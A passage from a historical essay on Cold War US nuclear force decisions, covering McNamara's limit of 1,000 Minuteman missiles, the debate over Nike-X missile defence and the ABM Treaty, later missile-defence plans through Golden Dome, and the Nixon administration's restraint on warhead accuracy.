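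McNamara planned to expand production to more than 60 Minutemen a month, with about 26 months between an order and a working missile. The country could therefore wait to see whether the Soviet force grew before building more missiles in response.

The services were divided over McNamara's plan. For the 1963 budget the Air Force wanted 600 more Minutemen in silos, while the Army, Navy and Marine Corps wanted at most 100, which was McNamara's own figure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, asked for 300. The *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) records the views of Kennedy's civilian and military advisers, who reviewed the plan that autumn. McNamara had convinced all of them that the country needed no more than he proposed, and most thought it needed less. They asked why it should have 41 Polaris submarines when the 29 already on order could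 threaten about 150 cities. They also wondered whether a force larger than retaliation required would provoke a Soviet build-up that might not otherwise happen, but admitted that nobody could analyse this with much confidence.

### The "no cities" speech

McNamara's middle course required the United States to be able to attack Soviet forces without also destroying Soviet society. The war plan he inherited did not separate the two, and he regarded it as "spasm war", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May 1962 he told NATO ministers in Athens that their main objective in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces while preserving allied society. He presented the idea publicly on 16 June in a speech at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor.

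Under this approach, the United States would answer an attack by hitting military targets and would keep other missiles in reserve. Soviet leaders whose cities were still standing would have a reason to spare American ones, and the reserve would give Washington something to bargain with. The approach would work only with missiles that did not have to be launched immediately, such as Polaris, and with commanders who could still communicate with their crews after a nuclear attack.

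The doctrine soon created trouble for McNamara inside the Pentagon. Its aim was to destroy Soviet forces, so every new Soviet missile was another target, and the Air Force could ask for more missiles to cover it. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of McNamara, describes the services using his strategy to justify larger forces, and even a first strike, just when he had realised that the build-up had to stop. Soviet planners also had reason to worry, because a plan to spare cities by hitting missiles could look very much like a plan to strike first.

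It was also unclear how anyone would follow the doctrine in practice. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a staff review for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported no known Soviet response to the offer. The staff officers could not see how the Soviets would destroy American bases without badly damaging nearby cities, or how Washington would tell an attack on bases from an attack on cities. By 1986 McNamara was not certain that the speech had been appropriate even in 1962, when by his count the United States had about twenty times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union.

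One of McNamara's remarks from this period fits badly with the speech. When the columnist Stewart Alsop told him that the CIA had found the Soviets starting to harden their missile sites, McNamara, by his own account, replied "thank God". Like Schelling, he wanted Soviet forces to be safe enough that Moscow would not feel pressed to fire first in a crisis. But silos would also put most Soviet missiles beyond the reach of a counterforce attack. That he welcomed them anyway is good evidence that he took crisis stability seriously.

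That November McNamara again rejected a full first-strike capability, and the Joint Chiefs replied that they had never asked for one. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their reply shows that they agreed it was infeasible. They wanted only the ability to attack first and weaken Soviet forces enough for the United States and its allies to emerge "with a relative power advantage". They argued that the American guarantee to Western Europe depended on this ability.

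This exposed a weakness in the 1961 memorandum. McNamara had defined a first-strike capability as one that would spare the United States severe damage, which made it easy to reject, but the Chiefs were asking for less. His warning about an arms race still applied, since a partial first-strike force would hardly have reassured Soviet leaders. But his argument that a first strike was infeasible didn't apply, because destroying half of the enemy's missiles has some value if war is coming anyway. The underlying disagreement was over how many American deaths a president would accept. McNamara thought no responsible leader would accept even a few Soviet weapons landing on American cities.

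### How the number became 1,000

McNamara reached the limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles less directly than he later suggested. In the 1986 interview he described it as a simple refusal of larger numbers. He recalled that the head of SAC had spoken to Kennedy of having 10,000 Minutemen, that the Air Force's chief of staff had cut the figure to 3,000, and that he himself had recommended 1,000. But in 1961 he planned for 900 missiles in silos by 1967 and 1,100 by 1969, plus 100 on railway cars. His goal for 1969 later stood at 1,300 before he lowered it to 1,200 in 1963.

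By then McNamara was defending the number in a new way, having made assured destruction a test that the force had to pass. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), by the budget director, Kermit Gordon, set out the criteria. After a Soviet attack, the United States had to be able to destroy 150 Soviet cities, half of the country's industrial capacity and its government and military controls, and to kill 30 per cent of its population, or 68 million people. Gordon attached McNamara's estimates for 1969, which varied the number of Minutemen within the overall force.

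| Minuteman missiles | Soviet deaths, expected conditions | Industry destroyed, expected conditions | Soviet deaths, pessimistic conditions | Industry destroyed, pessimistic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 million | 57% | 40 million | 30% |
| 950 | 158 million | 82% | 66 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | 160 million | 87% | 68 million | 51% |
| 1,200 | 164 million | 89% | 73 million | 53% |
| 1,400 | 165 million | 90% | 75 million | 54% |

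Under expected conditions, the United States would have met the criteria for deaths and industry without any Minuteman missiles. The first 950 would have added 43 million deaths, or about 45,000 per missile, while going from 1,200 to 1,400 would have added 1 million, or about 5,000 per missile. Later missiles would have killed fewer people because only smaller towns or ruins were left to hit. Minuteman was needed only in the pessimistic case, where 1,000 missiles exactly met the criterion of 68 million deaths and 950 fell just short. Gordon thought the shortfall was small enough to justify slowing the build-up, which would have saved $571 million in the 1965 budget.

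Carl Kaysen, the White House adviser who had proposed the small surprise attack in 1961, was more sceptical. In comments from October 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, he pointed out that the pessimistic case combined six unfavourable assumptions. Even if each had an even chance of being true, all six would be true only one time in 64. Building 1,200 missiles instead of 950 would cost about $1 billion more over five years. It would reduce American casualties in a war only from 84.5 million to 81 million, even with adequate fallout shelters and enough warning to hit Soviet forces.

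Kaysen also noticed that the justification changed every year, from controlled counterforce in 1961 to damage limitation in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. Meanwhile the planned total of land- and sea-based missiles stayed around 2,000, and the list of urgent Soviet targets shrank from 1,225 to 750. He suspected that McNamara had settled on "the minimum the Services will accept". He predicted that Alain Enthoven, McNamara's chief analyst, would respond to his criticism by changing the argument but not the figures. Kaysen did not press the point, because the saving in the next budget would be small and he did not want to give Senator Barry Goldwater's supporters an issue.

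McNamara considered it ordinary prudence to plan for the pessimistic case. The missiles he ordered would face whatever force the Soviets had five to seven years later, and in a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". But if both governments plan this way, each builds weapons to counter a force the other may never have intended to build, and may then give the other a reason to build it.

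The final number was lower than the one McNamara had defended against Gordon and Kaysen. In December 1964, in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he listed the size of the missile force as a major issue and priced 200 more Minutemen at $1.3 billion. By November 1965, in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, he was proposing to stay at "the previously approved level of 1,000".

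McNamara's criteria for assured destruction also changed. In 1964 he asked for the ability to kill about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry, but admitted that he could not say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack. In 1965 he defined assured destruction as the ability to deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads on Soviet cities. These thresholds were based more on the point beyond which extra warheads would add little destruction than on any knowledge of what Soviet leaders feared. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith acknowledged this reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), writing that the main reason for stopping at 1,000 missiles was that more would not be worth the cost. In 1986 McNamara said he was certain the Soviets would have found far less damage unacceptable.

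### The three postures of 1966

The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described three ways to build American forces. The country could seek only assured destruction and accept whatever damage limitation came with it. It could add a light layer of protection against the more likely Soviet attacks and against the small force that China might have in the 1970s. Or it could try to keep American deaths very low in the heaviest possible Soviet attack, however the Soviets responded.

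McNamara ruled out the most ambitious programme as very expensive and "probably infeasible". It was hard to promise low casualties regardless of what the Soviets did. If the United States defended its cities, the Soviets could restore their ability to retaliate by adding missiles on mobile launchers, which American forces would struggle to find. Striking first would not keep casualties low either. McNamara estimated that, with the forces planned for 1971, 28 per cent of Americans would die even after a pre-emptive American attack, compared with 30 to 45 per cent if the Soviets attacked cities and military targets together.

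By 1966 McNamara believed the Soviets were reacting. They seemed to view American forces "as we do theirs, as a potential first strike threat", and he thought they were putting small missiles into dispersed silos to protect them from an American attack. He had warned in 1961 that a full first-strike force would alarm Moscow, but the American force seemed to have alarmed it even though he had kept it well short of that.

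McNamara saw some advantage in being able to threaten Soviet missiles. If the Soviets spent heavily on large missiles with several warheads each and on a missile defence, a cautious Soviet planner might calculate that the missiles surviving an American pre-emptive strike could kill less than 10 per cent of Americans. To restore their deterrent, the Soviets would have to spend more on protecting their missiles, leaving less for threatening American ones. McNamara was therefore willing to keep exposed Soviet missiles in danger to push Moscow towards safer ones. This could make a crisis more stable in the long run, but it depended on the accurate American missiles that made a first strike thinkable.

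### Bargaining, budgets and war plans

McNamara's refusal to build a first-strike force limited the size of American counterforce, but critics can fairly object that the force he did build was still designed largely to attack Soviet forces. At least 85 per cent of the targets on his 1961 list for 1967 were military. He planned to hit them in retaliation, but Soviet leaders had no way to verify that. American officials were certainly considering a first strike. Military and intelligence leaders gave Kennedy an assessment of pre-emptive strike plans in July 1961, according to The American Prospect (1994). *Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961) shows that in October officials were still studying the advantages of striking first.

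Desmond Ball, a historian of the build-up, questioned whether analysis had much to do with the total. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) he criticised the official justification and emphasised the programmes that Kennedy inherited from Eisenhower, the politics of the missile gap and bargaining within the government. Much in the documents supports him. When the Chiefs complained in September 1961 about retiring the old B-47s, McNamara added five wings of them to his plan. Gordon's list of arguments against a cut included the other Chiefs' prior agreement to McNamara's number and the risk that Congress and the public would not accept a budget without a further strategic build-up. McNamara remembered constant pressure from Congress to buy more.

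Bargaining better explains why the force did not fall below 1,000 missiles than why it did not grow larger. Kennedy's advisers, Gordon and Kaysen all read the analysis as supporting fewer missiles, but political caution helped keep the number up. The Air Force wanted more than 2,000. McNamara needed an argument for refusing a powerful service while Congress was eager to spend, and he found one in diminishing returns.

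Assured destruction may also have been more a budget tool than a war plan. Enthoven and Smith wrote that it did not indicate how the United States would use its forces. McNamara disagreed in an interview, calling it "both a procurement criterion and a strategy". But he also described modifying Polaris and Minuteman so that a president could quickly change their targets, for instance to avoid cities, which would have been pointless if the only plan was to destroy them. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's review, spending on strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion in fiscal year 1962 to $5.1 billion in 1967, while the whole defence budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. Assured destruction therefore worked as a way to limit purchases. The limit mattered more for stability than McNamara's motive did, because Soviet planners could count silos without having access to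 his memoranda. However, the limit applied to missiles and not warheads, and by 1966 he planned to put several warheads on 400 of the 1,000 missiles.

Paul Nitze, who later became McNamara's deputy, thought the United States was giving up a valuable advantage. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter of a recent biography, recounts his belief that American nuclear superiority had mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara replied in effect that a lead of eight or nine to one was useless if neither side could benefit from starting a nuclear war. The crisis cannot settle the argument, because the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and Kennedy traded away the Jupiter missiles to end it.

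### Which reason the documents support best

Infeasibility is the best supported of McNamara's three reasons for rejecting a full first-strike capability. Pentagon analysts told him in January 1961 that such a capability was infeasible, and the Joint Chiefs, who disputed much else, conceded this in November 1962. The Pentagon's 1963 paper, as Kaysen summarised it, found that even 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion of defences could not keep American casualties below about 30 million. This evidence is strong for the later 1960s, when the missiles McNamara was ordering would be in service, but weaker for 1961, when Soviet forces were small and exposed.

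Solid figures also support the cost argument, though they do not quite match the reason McNamara gave, because he cared more about saving money than about moving it to the theatre forces. He planned to cut annual funding for strategic offensive forces from $8.9 billion in 1963 to $4.1 billion in 1967, while funding for general purpose forces rose only from $18.8 billion to $20 billion. When some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a larger Army in 1961, McNamara held to 14 divisions, although planning for 16 would have cost at most $200 million in the 1963 budget.

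In 1961 the arms-race argument was a single sentence, unsupported by any calculation. Kaysen doubted that a difference of a few hundred missiles would affect the Soviets much. But the arms-race argument is harder to separate from the argument that a first-strike force was infeasible than McNamara's list suggests. Such a force was infeasible largely because the Soviets could respond to it, and by 1966 McNamara was estimating that response in missiles and dollars.

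Refusing 2,300 Minutemen was restraint in the sense this history uses, because the country could have built them and McNamara gave the danger of an arms race as one reason for building fewer. Refusing a full first-strike capability was not, since American industry could not have produced one at any price. McNamara also recalled telling Kennedy in November 1962 that the United States should not have a first-strike force even if it could achieve one, but he believed that it could not, so he never had to make that choice.

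## Giving up a nationwide missile defence, 1963-1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor that tries to destroy an incoming warhead. By 1966 the US Army had an ABM system it wanted to build across the country, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it, and Congress had provided money that the Pentagon had not asked for. Six years later the United States signed a treaty that left nearly all Americans undefended. Interceptors become a problem when a country also has missiles that can strike first. By themselves they threaten nobody, which is why the decision can look perverse.

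### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

Suppose again that two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and that one of them builds a defence able to stop 200 warheads. If the other country fires all its missiles, 800 warheads get through and the defence makes little difference. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 800 missiles in their silos, the other has only 200 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all.

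The same interceptors could therefore save a country that strikes first but are nearly useless to one that waits. In Schelling's game, they raise *h*, the value of surprise. A real defence would let some warheads through, but the other side cannot count on it failing. That side can restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, which feeds an arms race, or by preparing to launch sooner, which makes a crisis more dangerous.

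Defending missile silos, by contrast, helps the retaliatory force survive while leaving cities exposed. However, some of the same radars and interceptors can also defend cities, so an opponent may reasonably wonder whether a defence of silos will grow into a defence of the country.

### How Nike-X would have worked

The Army's first system, Nike-Zeus, used slow interceptors and mechanically turned radars that could handle few objects at once. Crews had to fire while the target was still in space, where light decoys are hard to tell from warheads. Eisenhower refused to put it into production, and a 1963 attempt in the Senate to fund it failed. McNamara later told President Johnson that if the country had built the $13 to $14 billion system, it would have had to tear most of it out almost before it was working.

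Its successor, Nike-X, would have had two chances to destroy each warhead. A long-range radar would detect the incoming objects and compute their paths. The defence would then fire Spartan, a missile with a range of more than 400 nautical miles, whose nuclear warhead would destroy targets above the atmosphere with X-rays. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give some cover to the whole country. As the surviving objects fell into the atmosphere, the air would separate simple decoys from the heavier warheads. Sprint, a short-range missile that could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would then attack what was left. New radars would make this possible because they steered their beams electronically and could follow many objects at once.

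If cities had only short-range interceptors, an attacker could easily get around them by exploding weapons on the ground outside the defended areas and letting the wind carry the fallout in. The longer-range Spartan missile was supposed to prevent this, but it was still being designed in 1966.

McNamara doubted several other parts of the system. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates a region that radar cannot penetrate, and either a Soviet warhead or the defence's own could cause one. Neither country had tested enough weapons at those heights to know how many explosions would blind the radars. Better decoys might also fool the radars. Programmers would have to anticipate every form an attack might take. Of Sprint's first six test flights, one succeeded, two partly succeeded and three failed. Early tests often go badly, and the engineers expected to fix the missile, but they could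 test the whole system against a large attack only by computer simulation.

### The price of staying ahead

The Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) built on Glenn Kent's work on damage limitation. It examined how many people would survive if one country spent a given sum on causing damage and the other spent a given sum on preventing it.

Fallout shelters saved the most lives per dollar. For $5.2 billion, the country could build 240 million shelter spaces and save about 24 per cent of its population across a wide range of attacks. Spending $25 billion on missile and bomber defences would raise the share of Americans surviving an attack by 400 Soviet missiles from about 52 to 77 per cent. Each additional percentage point would therefore cost roughly five times as much as it did with shelters.

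The study also compared the cost of adding defences with the cost of overcoming them. It assumed that the Soviet Union had a defence as good as Nike-X, which would cost $2 million for every object it shot down. A thousand pounds of missile payload could hold five small warheads, so stopping them all would cost $10 million. Delivering another thousand pounds from new Polaris submarines would cost the United States about $7 million, so the attacker could stay ahead by spending about 70 cents for every dollar the defender spent.

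The study also considered the reverse case, assuming that American missiles hit Soviet silos before the Soviets retaliated. It found that if the United States spent as much on limiting damage as the Soviets spent on causing it, 70 to 75 per cent of Americans would survive the retaliation. In a population of 210 million, more than 50 million people would still die. A Soviet planner would fear this combination of American attack and defence most.

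The Department of Defense study nevertheless concluded that the country could greatly limit damage at a reasonable cost. Its figures support that conclusion if the aim is to save as many people as possible should war break out. They support it less if the aim is to escape mutual vulnerability, because the United States would have to keep matching Soviet spending and would still lose tens of millions of people in a war.

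### Twenty-five cities or fifty-two

In late 1966 McNamara compared two versions of Nike-X. Both would use Spartan missiles to cover the whole country. The smaller would add Sprint missiles at 25 cities and cost $10.3 billion, while the larger would add them at 52 cities and cost $19.8 billion. Both costs include better bomber defences and more shelters.

McNamara expected the final cost to be 50 to 100 per cent higher than estimated. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft of his recommendation to Johnson dated 2 December, predicted that places such as Tampa and Sacramento would object to paying taxes to protect New York while they were left undefended. He thought the programme, once started, would end up costing about $40 billion over ten years.

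The recommendation included estimates of American deaths in an all-out war in 1976. By then the larger version covered 50 cities.

| | Soviets strike first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 100 million | 80 million |
| 25 cities, no Soviet response | 15 million | 15 million |
| 50 cities, no Soviet response | 10 million | 5 million |
| 25 cities, Soviets add 200 mobile missiles | 90 million | 75 million |
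| 50 cities, Soviets add 650 mobile missiles | 75 million | 70 million |

McNamara argued that Moscow would base its reaction on the figures in the right-hand column. If the United States built the larger defence and then struck first, Soviet retaliation would kill 5 million Americans instead of 80 million. He thought the Soviet government would have to respond if it wanted to deter such an attack, and he called the assumption that it would not "most unrealistic".

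The December draft warned that small changes in the pattern of attack could alter the estimates greatly, and the estimates assumed that the interceptors worked well. Jeffrey Kitchen's *Force Structure* (1966), a State Department analysis of McNamara's earlier figures, reported much higher losses. In the worst Soviet attack on cities, as many as 45 per cent of Americans would die without either defence, 34 per cent with the 25-city defence and 22 per cent with the 52-city defence. The last two figures assumed that the Soviets did nothing to overcome the defence.

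Kitchen also noticed that the economic case against defence had weakened. Five years earlier, some estimates of relative cost had favoured the offence by 100 to 1. By the previous year the ratio had fallen to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and now a Soviet response might cost as much as the American defence. American missiles had become so accurate that the Soviets could no longer respond just by digging more silos. They would need mobile or defended missiles, which were expensive.

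By McNamara's figures, the cost to the Soviets of offsetting each dollar of American defence depended on how many Americans they thought they had to be able to kill. If 22 million were enough to deter an attack, the cost was 25 cents. It rose to a dollar at 44 million and about $1.67 at 66 million. His case therefore relied less on Soviet missiles being cheap than on the belief that Moscow would spend whatever it took.

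The Soviets could also respond more cheaply by putting several warheads and decoys on the large missiles they already had. That would raise American deaths in a Soviet first strike back to about 60 million with the larger defence and 90 million with the smaller. But those missiles would remain vulnerable in their silos, and Kitchen warned that Moscow might therefore feel more pressure to fire first in a crisis.

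In McNamara's own table, the larger defence still saves 25 million people after the Soviets respond. That is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that a Soviet response would leave the damage to the United States essentially unchanged. His argument would have been stronger if he had said that nobody could count on saving those lives, and that both countries would have spent tens of billions of dollars on the defence and the response to it.

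McNamara turned down the Joint Chiefs' request to deploy Nike-X, citing the uncertain Soviet response, the cost and the system's "relative ineffectiveness". The Chiefs noted that the Soviets were already building a defence around Moscow. He preferred to respond with missiles that could penetrate it, including some that carried several warheads. The Pentagon had already spent about $1.2 billion on ways to penetrate defences. European allies were generally hostile to an American system because they feared it would speed up the arms race. The British also worried that it would price them out of having nuclear weapons.

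At a White House meeting in January 1967, Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, went further than McNamara. He argued that more people would die in a nuclear war if both countries deployed defences, because each side tends to overbuild when it faces a defence of unknown quality.

### Kosygin's objection

Johnson held back deployment and asked the Soviets for talks. In June 1967 he met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and brought McNamara. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes a "bemused" Kosygin listening over lunch as McNamara explained why missile defences were destabilising.

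McNamara later recalled Kosygin replying that defence was moral and offence immoral. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records a milder but similar argument. Kosygin blamed tension on the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason", and asked what mankind would gain from an agreement that banned defences while the offensive race went on. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had argued that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach to the problem.

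Johnson and McNamara answered that they wanted to limit both offensive and defensive weapons. This addressed Kosygin's practical objection but not his moral one, which was close to American critics' argument that a government has a duty to defend its people. The reply is that a defence does not protect people if it leads the other side to build enough missiles to kill them anyway, or to fire earlier in a crisis. The moral question therefore depends on how the opponent will respond.

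Kosygin also had a strategic reason to refuse a limit on defences alone. The United States had more long-range missiles, and such a limit would have left the Soviet Union exposed to them. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he also objected that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the Vietnam War continued. The Glassboro summit ended without a date for negotiations.

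### A speech that argued one way and decided the other

On 18 September 1967, in San Francisco, McNamara gave his fullest public argument against a large missile defence. According to Canada Declassified's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, he objected less to the cost of a heavy system than to the strong motive it would give the Soviets to build enough missiles to cancel it out. He called this pattern the "action-reaction phenomenon". Time's *Defense the Missing Card* quotes his warning of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of new weapons. He then announced that the United States would build a thin system, soon named Sentinel, to protect the country against China.

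A thin defence made more technical sense against China, which had no intercontinental missiles yet. According to the December 1966 draft, a $3.3 billion defence could prevent almost all deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles, which would otherwise kill 4 per cent of Americans. But the draft also concluded that there was no hurry, because the United States could build its defence faster than China could build a significant missile force.

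Six weeks before the speech, Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow (1967), wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that China had been extremely cautious in military operations and that there was "no reason for panic". He expected American retaliatory power to deter China. McNamara had also never explained why the United States should accept vulnerability to the Soviet Union for the sake of stability but deny China a deterrent.

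Domestic politics explains the decision better. The Office of the Historian reports that McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, although he still thought deployment was wrong. A small system gave the Chiefs and Congress something before the 1968 election without committing the country to the full one. It could also help protect Minuteman silos. According to the press report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, the $5 billion plan got a generally favourable reaction in Congress. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, opposed a full system but hoped the small one would lead to negotiations.

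### Safeguard and the treaty

Residents around Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to the Army's plans to put Sentinel's nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. McNamara had instead expected cities without interceptors to demand them. In February 1969 Hubert Humphrey (1969), who had just lost the presidential election to Richard Nixon, said the country needed Sentinel's funding to fight poverty and urban decay.

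Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. Safeguard used much of the same equipment, but its first sites would protect Minuteman silos in North Dakota and Montana, far from any large city. This was better for crisis stability because it made a Soviet first strike harder without doing much to weaken Soviet retaliation. The Senate almost stopped it anyway. In August an amendment to block Safeguard tied at 50 votes to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against the amendment.

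Negotiations with the Soviets, delayed by the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, began in November 1969. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty, along with a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers. The treaty barred either country from defending its whole territory. It allowed each side two sites, one protecting its capital and the other a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. By comparison, the smaller of McNamara's two defences would have had 2,300 interceptors.

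The treaty also restricted large radars. Interceptors can be mass-produced quickly, but a large radar takes years to build and is easy to see from a satellite, so limiting radars gave each side early warning if the other began to prepare a nationwide defence. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow, while the Americans finished theirs in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

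### Whether the United States gave up anything it could have had

McNamara's refusal to start building Nike-X in 1966 counts as restraint. His main reason was the risk of an arms race, followed closely by doubts about performance. Sceptics can say that the defence would not have worked, and they are probably right about a heavy Soviet attack. The technical doubts were serious enough to justify waiting even if nobody had cared about stability. The sceptics are less clearly right about a partial defence, because McNamara's figures suggest that Nike-X might have saved many lives if it performed as its designers hoped. Both the Chiefs and Congress were willing to start building it that year.

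By 1969 political conditions had changed, and the president could barely get a few silo defences through the Senate. He could hardly have built interceptors around 50 cities, so the treaty gave up a system that Congress might well have rejected.

The historian John Maurer argues that Nixon used the negotiations for competitive advantage. In Maurer's account, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had little faith in mutual vulnerability as an ideal. They traded a defence that was losing support at home for a freeze on the number of Soviet launchers, which was growing faster than the American number, and they remained free to make American missiles more accurate and add warheads to them. The 1972 agreements fit this interpretation well because they limited neither improvement.

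Maurer's argument makes the treaty weaker evidence of what Nixon believed, but it has less bearing on the treaty's effects. Both governments declared in the preamble that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of war. Whatever Nixon's motives were, Soviet planners no longer had to prepare for a large American defence. The Soviet Union still kept adding warheads through the 1970s, so removing one reason for an arms race was not enough to stop it.

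### From the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan revived the idea of a nationwide defence, saying he hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's arms control adviser, said that the country should deploy a defence only if the system could survive an attack and adding to it cost less than the missiles needed to overcome it. The Pentagon had made the same cost comparison in 1964. The programme spent roughly $30 billion in a decade without producing a defence that met Nitze's test.

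The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the danger now came from terrorists and states such as North Korea. The defence that followed, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, was far too small to stop a Russian attack.

President Donald Trump's Golden Dome would go much further. He announced the plan in 2025 at a price of $175 billion. He promised that it would protect the whole country from missiles launched anywhere in the world, partly with interceptors in space, and that it would be finished before his term ends in January 2029. As of late 2026, no such shield exists.

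Robert Peters (2026) makes the supporters' case in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. He worries less about an all-out attack than about an enemy who fires a handful of missiles to frighten Washington out of defending an ally. Against a good defence, that enemy would have to launch dozens or hundreds, which would almost certainly bring a massive response, so it might decide not to attack at all. Peters adds that mutual vulnerability was an arrangement for two countries. Russia and China together might disarm the United States even though neither could alone.

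He also denies that defences cause arms races, and says that none followed the American withdrawal in 2002. Russia did reduce its deployed warheads in the following years. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled an intercontinental glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other weapons designed to evade American defences, and presented them as an answer to the withdrawal. This doesn't prove that the withdrawal caused the programmes, since Putin may have wanted them anyway and had reasons to blame Washington, but it does suggest that Peters's claim is too strong.

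Critics repeat McNamara's objection that opponents will add missiles and decoys, and they also object to the cost. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so only a small fraction would be close enough to hit a missile soon after launch, and the United States would have to buy many for each one it could use. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

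Peters answers the charge that a shield would tempt its owner to strike first by pointing out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first 15 years of the Cold War, when it had the advantage. Eisenhower's rejection of preventive war supports this fair point about American intentions. But Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for what American forces could do under a future president. Peters nearly concedes this when he writes that a country with both a secure second strike and first-strike superiority might look "destabilizing and highly threatening" to weaker rivals, and that stability among three nuclear powers may depend on politics as well as weapons.

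## Restraint on accuracy and none on multiple warheads, 1967-1974

The 1972 agreements limited neither the accuracy of missiles nor the number of warheads on each one. American officials held back on accuracy but not on multiple warheads. Between 1969 and 1971 the Pentagon and Congress rejected several programmes to make warheads accurate enough to attack silos, partly to avoid alarming Moscow. In the same years the Nixon administration tested and deployed multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), and within a decade Soviet MIRVs threatened American silos.

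### Nixon's criteria for sufficiency

By 1969 the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in ICBMs, and Nixon needed a way to say how much was enough. He called his standard "sufficiency". The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), also known as NSDM-16, set out four requirements for American forces:

1. They must be able to retaliate strongly enough to deter an all-out surprise attack.
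2. They must leave the Soviet Union with "no incentive to strike the United States first in a crisis".
3. They must prevent the Soviet Union from causing significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer itself.
4. They must include defences that keep the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch low.

The second criterion made crisis stability official policy. The main way to meet it was to protect American missiles. But it was also a reason not to threaten Soviet missiles, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them. The third criterion could favor threatening them, since one way to keep the damage even is to destroy Soviet missiles before they launch. NSDM-16 did not rank its four criteria.

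Arms Control Wonk (2013) describes sufficiency as Nixon's way to mollify hawks while he pursued agreements with Moscow, which would explain why the criteria allowed for both aims. The criteria still mattered inside the government. According to the Office of the Historian's 1973 *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, NSDM-16 was the only formal presidential guidance on nuclear policy apart from instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviets. It covered which weapons to buy but not how to use them.

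### Turning down accuracy

Halving a missile's average miss distance does as much against a silo as raising its yield about eightfold. In 1972 each Minuteman III warhead had a yield of 170 kilotons, and half of them would land within about 970 feet of the target. The Pentagon wanted to reduce that distance to 450 feet and raise the yield to about 500 kilotons. If an existing warhead had a 30 per cent chance of destroying a particular silo, the formula for kill probability gives a chance of about 52 per cent with the higher yield alone, about 80 per cent with the better accuracy alone, and about 96 per cent with both.

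In October 1969 a House subcommittee released testimony in which General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, said that the Air Force was pushing for a "hard target killer". Two Republican senators, Jacob Javits of New York and Edward Brooke of Massachusetts, wrote to ask whether policy had changed. The White House's *Brooke Letter* (1972), a file of memoranda and drafts, records what followed. On 19 December David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Air Force to postpone the Mark 19, a proposed higher-yield warhead for Minuteman III, and any other hard-target capability for ICBMs until the outcome of SALT was clearer. He did not want even to appear to undermine the talks.

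Ten days later Nixon assured Brooke that the purpose of American forces was to deter, "not to threaten any nation with a first strike". He added that the United States had no current programme to develop a hard-target MIRV. Brooke later made this assurance sound broader than it was. Nixon promised nothing about future programmes, and he defended advanced research while acknowledging that some methods of getting through defences could also improve accuracy and yield.

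Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, went further in a letter to Brooke in November 1970, writing that the United States was not seeking any weapon that "could reasonably be construed as having" a first-strike potential. By this test, how the Soviets might reasonably interpret a weapon mattered as well as how the United States intended to use it.

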